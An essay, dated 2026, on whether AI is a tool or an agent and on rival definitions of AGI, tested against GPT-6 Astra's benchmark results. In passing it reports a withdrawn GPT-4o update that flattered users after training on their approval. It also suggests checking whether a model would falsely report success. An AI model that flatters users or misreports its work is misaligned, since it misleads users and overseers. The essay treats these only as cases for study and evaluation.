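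Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. AlphaGo, the Go program, first learned to predict moves from records of human games, and became superhuman only after it played against itself and tried moves not in the records. A system that can choose which data to learn from, look things up or spend longer on hard problems should likewise beat one that can't. Gwern adds that an agent can always limit itself to giving answers, so the best agent should never do worse than the best tool, provided it has learned when not to act.

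The arithmetic about speed is sound, but it covers only time. Chess players find out within hours whether they have lost, but an error in a tax return or a hiring decision may stay hidden for years, and the reviewer the company dropped may have been the only person likely to notice it. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change.

Gwern uses "action" very broadly in the argument about intelligence, to include a network's selection of which parts of a sentence to focus on and a training program's choice of examples. A developer can use all of these methods in training and then sell a chatbot that only replies. The argument is therefore a good reason to train models in agent-like ways, but a weaker reason to let the finished product act by itself.

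Drexler built his alternative on this separation between developing a system and using it. He defines general intelligence as the ability to develop new capabilities, and points out that developing a capability is itself a job. AI companies can automate that job piece by piece, with different systems to interpret requests and to propose, test and criticise designs. Together, these services could eventually perform any task without a single agent that can do everything and has far-reaching goals.

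A service with a bounded task can still use broad knowledge. A translation system, for example, benefits from knowing history, psychology and engineering, but its job ends once it has translated the text. Customers want specific results, such as a translation, a car journey or a spacecraft design, so Drexler saw little practical reason to build an all-purpose agent that modifies itself. Developers can also test separate services one at a time and use some of them to check others.

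Gwern and Drexler agree that customers pay for results. Gwern infers that customers will prefer a system that delivers the result without their involvement, while Drexler infers that a service built for that result is enough. A self-driving taxi fits both predictions, since it acts alone and does one job. Drexler's account allows for such agents. He also conceded that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, that people could combine services into an agent, and that somebody would probably build AGI agents unless others actively prevented it.

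### What the products of 2025 and 2026 bear out

The original ChatGPT had already shown, as Karnofsky claimed, that a system can have broad ability without being an agent, since it left the action to its users. But it was not the transparent adviser he had in mind, because users could not easily inspect its reasons. Google Maps displays alternative routes with their times, whereas a chatbot usually gives one answer, without scoring the alternatives or predicting what will happen to someone who follows it.

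Putting the execution step back also proved easy. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI began to sell Claude Code and Codex, agents that edit files and run programs. They use the same kind of model that answers questions in a chat window. The software around the model makes them agents by feeding it the result of each step and giving it permission to act. A commenter on Karnofsky's text had predicted this, writing that the technology for a tool AGI would also be the technology for an agent AGI. A supplier can therefore turn a deployer's tool into an agent by updating the surrounding software, without changing the model.

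These products bear out Gwern's prediction that companies would build agents and customers would want them. Developers also now use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards, to train models on math and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. This fits the argument that acting improves ability. But many people still use AI as a tool, asking a chatbot for one answer at a time, and coding agents can pause for a person's approval before they run a command. The existence of these products doesn't show whether a company that removes the reviewer gets better work or only faster work.

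Yudkowsky worried about systems that select answers by the reader's reaction, and something similar but milder has happened. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and said it had given too much weight to their short-term feedback. Training on approval was enough to produce the flattery, so there is no need to suppose that the model had a plan. The episode does not test Yudkowsky's broader claim, which concerned searches far more powerful than any human's.

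Drexler's predictions have a mixed record. He expected translation, theorem proving and military strategy to come from largely separate systems, but a single language model now translates, programs and tutors. However, he defined a service by what it does, not how it is built, and companies do sell one model inside many products that each do a limited job. It is still unclear whether a collection of much more capable services would remain as easy to control as he hoped.

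### Present-day arguments that AI is a tool

Much of the recent writing that treats AI as a tool is about its place in society more than about software design. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they count as normal technologies even though both transformed the world. They reject utopian and dystopian forecasts because both treat AI as something like a separate species. They argue that invention, product development and adoption happen on different timescales, so laboratory advances reach hospitals and courts slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. They favour policies that build resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harms it did not foresee.

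*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply posted online, objects that gradual adoption does not show that people can control AI as they control a tool. This is a fair objection. Slow adoption gives society time to learn from failures, but it doesn't limit what one agent can do at one company. An agent with permission to delete records can delete the wrong ones on its first day, even if few other companies have bought it.

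Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, call the discussion of large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". They argue that such models let people use information that others have accumulated, and compare the models with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies. Shalizi (2025), a co-author, explains that a cultural technology changes how ideas pass from one mind to another, as printing did, and that language models are less like minds than like a new way of retrieving information. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, call it a category error to see these models as self-motivated agents in the making.

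This account explains well why a chatbot can be so knowledgeable without having investigated anything, and it draws attention to the people who wrote the material. It supports the tool conception less than it first appears to. A library is a tool for its reader, but a market or a bureaucracy serves no single user's goal and can act on people who never asked it to. The account also concerns the model more than the system around it. Even if a language model is only a way to retrieve what people have written, a company can connect it to a payment system and let it run overnight.

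*AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025), an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, responds to the historian Yuval Harari's claim that AI is an agent because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan distinguishes three ways of describing AI: as a competitor that displaces people, as a collaborator that works beside them, and as a tool under their control. She rejects the competitor view because it transfers agency from people to machines, or really to whoever designs and controls the machines. She argues that the collaborator view fails because collaboration requires partners of similar status who can act intentionally and bear moral responsibility.

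By Margaryan's high standard, an agent must act with forethought and intention, regulate its own behaviour and reflect on itself, and she holds that machines currently can't do this. If she is right, nobody should hold a chatbot morally responsible for anything. But she and the companies that sell "agents" largely mean different things by the word. Software can run for hours and send emails without meeting her standard, and its supervisor still needs to know about those emails.

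In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue that developers should build a "Scientist AI", designed to explain the world rather than act in it. One part would generate theories to account for data, and another would answer questions using those theories. Both would represent their uncertainty explicitly, so that the system does not become overconfident in a single theory. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

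The proposal resembles Karnofsky's tool, but it answers Yudkowsky's objection more directly because the designers would train the system to explain data rather than to please its readers. Gwern's economic argument still applies, since a company that wants its billing fault fixed by morning has little use for a system that only explains the fault. Using the system as a guardrail is more practical because the company can keep its agent and add a check. The guardrail would work only if its estimates of harm were accurate.

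### Whether language models have beliefs and goals

Several of these arguments assume that a language model has no desires, but some philosophers are less sure. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) sets aside whether models are conscious and asks whether they have the simpler states people use every day to explain behaviour, such as beliefs, desires and intentions. He also asks whether it is appropriate for users to attribute these states to models.

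People who see models as mindless machines answer no to both questions. They often argue that a model just predicts the next piece of text, so there is nothing left for beliefs to explain. Shevlin thinks this conclusion is hasty. He draws on the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that one can describe the same system at several levels, including what it computes, the procedure it uses and the hardware it runs on. A description at one level need not rule out another, as with Dennett's chess computer. Shevlin concedes that the argument has some force against "deep" psychological concepts, which depend on how a system works inside, but he counts belief and desire as "shallow" ones, which depend on this much less.

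On the role-play view, models have no beliefs, but it is useful to talk as if they did, much as readers discuss the motives of a character in a novel. Shevlin raises two difficulties. First, developers now design chatbots to seem human, so users are likely to stop pretending and mean what they say. He cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in 70 countries, in which about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was conscious. Second, a role normally needs someone to play it, so the comparison brings back the agent it was meant to remove. Only the second difficulty counts against the view itself, since talk of a model's beliefs can still be a useful fiction even if some users take it literally.

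Shevlin develops a third view, that models may count as minimal cognitive agents with limited states that resemble beliefs and desires. This view requires treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, so that a language model could have more of it than simpler systems and less than a person. Shevlin goes further than Dennett's intentional stance by asking whether attributing these states might be warranted, not only whether it is useful.

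Whether a system has beliefs and desires would not settle whether it is a tool. A guide dog has desires and still serves its handler's purposes. In 2012, a faulty program lost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour, though few people would attribute beliefs to that program. Gwern did not find the loss surprising, because high-speed trading leaves little room for people to check a program's orders before they reach the market.

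If Shevlin is right that training can give a model something like desires, a deployer can't assume that the model has no aims beyond the user's instructions. The deployer has to test whether it does, for example by giving it a task on which an honest report of failure would look worse than a false report of success.

### What the system is and how people should use it

"AI is a tool" may be a description of a system as having the three features of a tool, or a recommendation that people build and use AI so that it has them. Margaryan moves between the two, writing that machines lack the features of an agent and that AI should remain firmly under human control. Narayanan and Kapoor are more explicit, presenting "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction and a prescription. People can test the description against a record of what a system did and had permission to do,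 but judging the recommendation requires weighing what they gain and lose by keeping control.

Describing AI as a tool doesn't establish that it should remain one. If AI could never be anything else, nobody would need to urge people to keep it a tool. And the owner of a system that is a tool today may have good reason to let it act on its own. An airbag that waited for the driver's approval, for example, would be useless. The description can still show that keeping AI a tool is practical, and Drexler uses it this way when he says his model both describes and prescribes. Developers were already building task-focused services, so they could easily continue. This argument weakens as more developers build general-purpose agents.

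People who describe AI in opposite ways can also reach the same recommendation. Bengio and colleagues want non-agentic AI because they think developers are on the way to building dangerous agents. The reply to Narayanan and Kapoor calls their picture of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong", but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct for other reasons. Colleagues who disagree about what an AI system is may therefore still agree on how to supervise it.

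A recommendation to treat AI as a tool is not evidence that it is one. A company's policy may state that AI is only a tool, but its billing agent can still email customers until someone removes its permission. Over time, though, the recommendation can make the description true by changing what people build. *AI is Like…*, a survey of 55 comparisons for AI published by the Institute for Law & AI, describes how Soviet philosophers rejected the analogy between people and machines, and Soviet science came to regard computers solely as "tools to think with". Researchers there turned towards managing large systems, while the US government spent $1 billion on a programme to build machines that think.

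The same survey lists "agent" among the terms for how AI works and "tool" among the terms for how people relate to it. Both can therefore apply to the billing system, which works as an agent even if the company uses it as a tool. A deployer can record the two separately, with one list of everything the system can do with its current permissions and another of everything the organisation wants it to do unsupervised. Anything only on the first list needs a narrower permission or an approval step.

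## Judging how general the system's intelligence is

A list of permissions shows what a system may do, but not how many kinds of work it can do well. Suppose a company has watched its billing agent succeed at forty different jobs and wants to give it a forty-first. The forty successes are some reason to expect another if the agent has one general ability, but very little reason if it has forty separate skills. Researchers have tried to define general intelligence precisely enough to test for it, but each definition calls for measuring something different.

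The differences between definitions of AGI became a subject of public argument in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its president said he thought AGI had arrived. Whether he was right depends largely on which definition he meant.

### Success in every possible environment

The most abstract definition is in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. They had surveyed some 70 informal definitions and concluded that most came down to an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game with a score. Their formula for an agent's intelligence is:

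Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), added up over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, as long as the total reward in each has an upper limit.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
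- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment receives. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

In *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter explain that they could not weight all environments equally because there are infinitely many of them, so they gave simpler ones more weight. This favours agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

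The weights can have a large effect on an agent's score. If there are only two environments, with complexities of 2 and 5 bits, their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. An agent that expects a reward of 0.8 in the simpler environment and 0 in the other scores 0.2, while an agent that expects 0.4 in the simpler one and the maximum of 1 in the other scores only about 0.13.

Nobody can calculate the full score, because it requires K for every environment. Finding K means finding the shortest program for an environment, and so ruling out all the shorter ones. Some of those never stop running, and no general method can identify which. This is the halting problem, which *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives as the reason the measure is incomputable. K also depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, but the simplest environments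 have most of the weight in the score, so even a few bits could change which of two agents ranks higher.

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) treats the formula as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. An evaluator can test an agent on a sample of environments, but the result depends on the sample. The formula could in principle rank two agents, but it could not establish that either had reached human level, because it has no pass mark and makes no reference to people.

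### Efficiency in learning new skills

Legg and Hutter's formula gives an agent credit for success however it came by it. François Chollet thought this was a mistake in most tests of AI. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he points out that a developer can produce high skill at any number of tasks by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice, and the resulting system may be unable to do anything else. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking account of three things:

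- Priors are what the system has before it starts to learn.
- Experience is how much practice it gets.
- Generalization difficulty is how far the tasks differ from what it has practised.

If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same practice, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. An evaluator would need tasks that are new to the system, and would measure how much practice it needs to master them. This is hard with a language model, because people outside the company that made it rarely know what its training data contained.

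*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that intelligence in the everyday sense is just efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. That seems right. A retired surgeon who now learns slowly still has her judgment, which a hospital might reasonably care about more than how fast she learns.

Chollet defines intelligence relative to a range of tasks and says that AI researchers should use the human range for comparison. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who formerly led AI research at Meta, objects to calling that range general. He argues that human intelligence is highly specialised for the physical world and for dealing with other people, and that it seems general only because we cannot conceive of the problems we are unable to grasp. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was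 confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis argued that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but that the human brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

LeCun is right that no human would do well across all of Legg and Hutter's environments, and Hassabis does not claim otherwise. They disagree partly about what "general" means, but the disagreement also affects evaluation. An evaluator who accepts LeCun's point will ask what range of tasks a system covers instead of looking for one that can do everything. For a deployer, the relevant range is usually the tasks humans can do, because people did the work before.

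### Performance compared with that of people

Several definitions make the comparison with people explicit. The best known is Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, in which Morris and colleagues separate performance, or how well a system does a task, from generality. They add another scale for autonomy:

| Level | Performance | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | No AI: a person does everything |
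| 1 | Emerging: equal to an unskilled adult or somewhat better | Tool: a person controls the task and the AI automates mundane parts |
| 2 | Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Consultant: the AI does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it |
| 3 | Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Collaborator: person and AI work together as equals |
| 4 | Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile | Expert: the AI leads, and a person guides it or does parts of the task |
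| 5 | Superhuman: better than every person | Agent: the AI works with full autonomy |

How well a system performs does not determine whether it works as a tool, since even a superhuman chess program can be used as one. "Expert" also means different things in the table's two columns.

Morris and colleagues rate AI systems by level of performance, and each level has a narrow and a general version. They place AlphaGo at the narrow version of the "Virtuoso" level. To count as general at a given level, a system must reach that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They rated the chatbots of the time "Emerging AGI". *Defining AI Agents* notes that they judge a system by what it can do, not by the process inside it.

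In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise the grid for making generality all or nothing, and they offer five levels instead. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a middle column, "broad", for systems that handle varied tasks in several domains. Either approach would suit a deployer better than the grid, because the product it buys will probably fall between narrow and fully general.

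Assigning the percentiles also requires data that few evaluators have. To place a system at the 50th percentile for translation, an evaluator needs scores from skilled translators on the same texts under the same conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the DeepMind levels, finds that existing tests lack robust comparisons with human performance and do not cover the full breadth of human cognition.

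Under OpenAI's charter, AI counts as AGI if it works with a high degree of autonomy and does better than people at most "economically valuable work". This definition requires breadth, performance and autonomy together, so a system that did every job brilliantly but waited for approval at each step would not qualify. An evaluator would need a list of occupations, a value for each kind of work, and a fair way to compare the system with the people who do it. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, objects in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that wages, regulation and institutions determine what counts as valuable. Her objection is sound because if the pay for a job fell by half, the system's score could change while the system stayed the same.

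### Scores from human ability tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, without reference to economics. To measure this, the researchers use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from over a century of test results. They adapt human tests to measure ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, and count a score of 100% as AGI.

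| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

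GPT-5's total of 57% depends heavily on weighting the ten abilities equally. It gets 36 of the 40 points for the first four abilities in the table, or 90%, but only 21 of the 60 for the rest, or 35%. An evaluator who cared mostly about office work could defend a much higher total, and one who wanted a system to learn a job over several months could defend a much lower one. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that other weights would be reasonable. They also warn that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores.

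*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also criticizes averaging because it can give a high total to a system that lacks an essential ability. Multiplying the ten scores would avoid this but would overcorrect, since GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make its total zero.

Developers can also use a model's strength to hide a weakness. For example, they can paste a project's whole history into each request to a model that cannot store new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say they create a brittle illusion of generality. The lack of lasting memory matters when the job is a year of dealing with the same client, but it may not matter for a contract review that fits into one request.

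A test designed for people may also not measure the same thing in a machine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that research on human test-takers can't settle whether it does, and that evaluators still have to choose the weights, the adapted questions and the conditions for memory and tools. For example, a digit-span test measures a person's working memory well because people find long lists of digits hard to remember, but the list stays in a language model's input while it answers.

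### Whether abilities rise together

People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on very different ones, so someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be good at puzzles with shapes. Psychologists describe this pattern with a general factor, *g*. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that *g* sits at the top of the model of human intelligence, with the broad abilities below it and more than 80 narrow ones below those. Hendrycks and colleagues use the broad abilities and add up the scores, so their total doesn't depend on AI systems also having a general factor.

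If AI systems have a general intelligence factor, a model that is ahead on one benchmark should tend to be ahead on others. Hendrycks and colleagues cite evidence for this from Ilić and Gignac and from Ren and colleagues, who found that many AI capabilities correlate highly with the amount of computing used in initial training, so models trained with more computing tend to do better on many tests at once.

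But the pattern has large exceptions. In the launch results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Astra score almost the same on one coding benchmark, DeepSWE (73.8% and 74.1%), but very differently on another, Terminal-Bench 4.0 (19.1% and 57.9%). Someone who had seen only the DeepSWE scores would have badly misjudged how Gemini would do on Terminal-Bench. A general factor can exist despite such cases, since it describes a tendency across many models and tests, but it would be a poor guide to how one model will do on one task.

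Even a strong general factor would leave its cause open. Developers train systems on many subjects at once and try to improve on all the popular benchmarks, so scores could rise together without any single underlying ability. Ilić and Gignac ask in their paper's title whether their results indicate artificial general intelligence or "achievement", meaning skills a system has learned.

The factor would also not show that a system is as capable as a person. It describes differences between models, and these could be consistent even if every model fell far short of human ability.

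Correlating test scores across models cannot reveal a weakness that every model shares, because a test on which all models get the same result adds nothing to the correlation. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both score zero for long-term memory storage. GPT-5's total score is 30 points higher than GPT-4's, but all of the gain came from seven of the ten abilities, and scores for the other three did not change. A deployer who saw only the higher total might expect memory to have improved as well.

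### GPT-6 Astra and its two scores

At the launch of Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He left readers to decide whether the model qualified and added, "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote a few days later that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that neither man specified a definition or a test.

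Much of the argument was about one benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, from ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests on Chollet's ideas. A system plays turn-based games it has never seen, without instructions, and has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among those who completed it. The score compares the system's moves with that baseline, so it depends on how efficiently the system plays as well as on how much it finishes.

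In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the same model has two very different headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. The main difference was in the harness, the software around a model that controls what it can use and remember:

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| What the model keeps between moves | Notes that it chooses to write down | Its own hidden reasoning as well |
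| Long games | The model must decide what to preserve | The software condenses the earlier conversation |
| Score with maximum reasoning effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Score with high reasoning effort | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Score with no reasoning effort | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores also come from different effort settings, but this explains little of the gap. At the same maximum setting, changing the harness raised the score by about 36 points.

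OpenAI had described the cause in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In the official harness at the time, its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost its private reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game again each turn. In long games, it also could no longer see its earliest moves. Keeping the reasoning and condensing old material raised Sol's score on the public set of games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on that set.

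ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, but by this estimate an average player is much less efficient than that figure suggests. Even Astra's lower score might therefore beat a typical tester's, though the 62.7% comes from a different set of games, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The other harness shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. Both are reasonable things to measure, and letting a model remember its earlier thinking is fair because a person playing the game does the same. But scores from the two harnesses shouldn't be compared directly. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage did this, setting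 Astra's 99.9% from the other harness against Sol's 7.8% from the Standard one. On the Standard harness alone, the increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

A deployer will use a model inside particular software, and that software can matter as much as the choice of model. Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level when run in a harness that Nvidia built. A benchmark result from one harness is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will perform in another.

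ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the benchmark, it said with good reason that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most work lacks.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". According to Expansión, Marcus also said that Astra falls short of conventional definitions of AGI, because progress in areas such as programming doesn't establish the same ability in general. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do.

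Forrester, a consultancy, accuses critics of unfairly raising the standard for AGI. Marcus helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, but in this dispute he cited ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage had proposed, of which a system should complete at least eight. Forrester says that several of these tasks are closer to tests of superintelligence. It may be right, but that doesn't support Huang's claim that Astra is AGI. Under the definition Marcus helped write, Astra would need a score of 100%, and Huang did not offer one.

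### Where the verdicts on Astra part

Walsh's example of the eight-year-old shows how much the judgment depends on the definition of AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Under that definition, a single skill that children can learn and Astra cannot would disqualify it. Morris and colleagues require a level of performance on most tasks, so failing at a few things children can do would not disqualify it.

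Astra gets its best result under Chollet's approach. With its reasoning retained, it needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines, and says it was wrong. However, the move count covers only experience inside the game. The AI researcher Joscha Bach argues in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet first. Under Chollet's approach, that reading also counts as experience, and nobody has compared it with what a human player brings to the game.

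On the charter definition, Business Standard judges that Astra moves further towards autonomy than any earlier OpenAI model. The evidence on valuable work is thinner. OpenAI reports scores of 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam (a set of professional assignments) and 41.4% on AutomationBench (multi-step business workflows). None of these figures measures how often Astra outperforms the people who do such work. OpenAI built GDPval to measure this, using tasks from real occupations, but EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that OpenAI had reported no GDPval result for Astra. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra ranked lower than its predecessor on an independent version of GDPval that covers 44 occupations.

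OpenAI also uses a looser definition, systems that are "generally smarter than humans". This fits Brockman's remark better, but Johnson asks which humans it means and what the systems are smarter at. Without those answers, an evaluator can't measure whether a system meets the definition.

| Definition | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: reward across all computable environments | Nobody can compute the score | None possible |
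| ARC Prize, after Chollet: any human skill, learned as efficiently | More efficient than the human baseline on 96% of levels, in one kind of game | Met in those games, not shown elsewhere |
| Morris and colleagues: a percentile of skilled adults on most tasks | Excellent in mathematics, but few comparisons with skilled adults in other fields | At least "Emerging"; "Competent" is plausible but not established |
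| OpenAI's charter: outperforms humans at most valuable work | Mixed results on professional tasks, without a human comparison | Not shown |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: ten human abilities | Strong in mathematics and reasoning; some abilities not directly tested | No more than 90% if it still cannot store long-term memories |

The last verdict is partly a guess about memory. Astra can keep searchable notes to help it stay on course during a long programming job. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call this a workaround, because the model itself learns nothing. In April 2026, Hassabis named continual learning as an unsolved problem.

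Astra has not been shown to be AGI under any of the five definitions, but none of them rules out that it is close. Most of the verdicts are open because nobody has run the right comparison, so a deployer shouldn't take "not shown" to mean that Astra fails the definition.

### Claims and results since October 2026

In October Hassabis said that he expected AGI by 2028 or 2029, according to the Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In December 2025 he had estimated five to ten years. Inc. Russia reports that Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in November. Both men now expect AGI sooner than they did, but neither treats the models of 2026 as AGI.

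OpenAI replaced Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the new model scored 5.2 points higher than the old one on Agents' Last Exam and 6.2 points higher on GDPval v2, an internal successor to GDPval. These results compare models with each other, so they don't help answer the charter's question about human workers. On a test of analysing real spreadsheets and reports, the new model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. A model can evidently improve on a measure of intelligence while getting worse at the work someone wants from it. After trying the new model, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *AI #197* that it was more intelligent but had become less useful in many ways.

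The most striking result was in mathematics. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof ran to more than 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. By 27 November Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had completed independent technical checks, and the proof passed all the main ones. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for a proof, had not yet recognised it.

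Elon Musk wrote two days after the announcement that "undeniable superintelligence has arrived", according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). LeCun replied that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, but no car can yet drive itself in all conditions. He added that robots cannot match an untrained eight-year-old.

The two men were using different measures. The proof, if mathematicians accept it, is performance at the highest level in one field, and people contributed to it. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies for that month's discoveries. LeCun's example is about efficient learning, so it is strong on Chollet's definition. It counts for much less on Morris's and Hendrycks's definitions, which leave out physical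 skills. A superb mathematician who can't drive is still generally intelligent by those standards, and a machine that can't drive might be too.

### Whether AGI is already here, and whether to keep the word

Some researchers think the argument about Astra came years late. A comment published in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that current AI already has human-level general intelligence by reasonable standards. People don't have to be perfect or master every field to be considered intelligent, and the comment argued against holding machines to a higher standard.

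Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google separates how general a system is from how capable it is. He tells Musser that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. He and Peter Norvig made this case in 2023, arguing that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. A model has to learn a lot about the world to predict the next word in any text, and people can then ask it for almost anything. The novelist Robin Sloan, quoted in Willison (2026), also argues that earlier landmark systems such as AlphaGo each had a particular purpose, while language models went beyond theirs.

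This is a good account of what changed with language models, but it is much less useful as a reason to rely on one. The chatbot that got the tax bill wrong was general in this sense, since it accepted the question and produced a relevant answer. The *Nature* article makes a stronger claim, about human level as well as breadth, which needs comparisons with people that are largely missing. The article is right, though, that critics should not hold AI to a standard that no human meets.

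Others would drop the term AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recently called it "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age. Even Brockman called it a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the Astra launch, and when reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as Siegler recounts. Johnson argues that nobody can establish whether Astra is AGI because the term has no stable definition. Until April 2026, a judgment that OpenAI had reached AGI would have ended its revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft, but TechTrenches reports that the two companies then agreed to continue the payments through 2030 whatever OpenAI's technology achieved.

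Hendrycks and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same confusion, and want a concrete definition of AGI so that people can see how far away it is. A shared standard would help researchers who track progress over many years, and any governments that wanted to attach rules to a threshold. But the definitions disagree because people want to know different things, such as how fast a system learns or whose work it could do. Better drafting won't remove that disagreement, so a deployer has little to gain from waiting for a better definition.

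### What an evaluator can say without the word

An evaluator can report most of what matters about Astra in a sentence such as: "With its reasoning kept between moves, the model needed fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of levels in unfamiliar puzzle games." This specifies the tasks, the set-up and the people used for comparison. Someone who thinks Astra is AGI and someone who thinks the idea is nonsense could both accept it, and a buyer can see that the result doesn't cover work with invoices.

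The company with the billing agent can run its own small test of generality. It could choose ten jobs that nobody has given the agent, some close to the forty it has done and some quite different, and have an experienced employee do the same ten with the same instructions. For each job, it would record whether the result was right and how much correction the agent needed. The test has to use the software and permissions that the agent will have in daily use, because Astra's score changed when its harness did.

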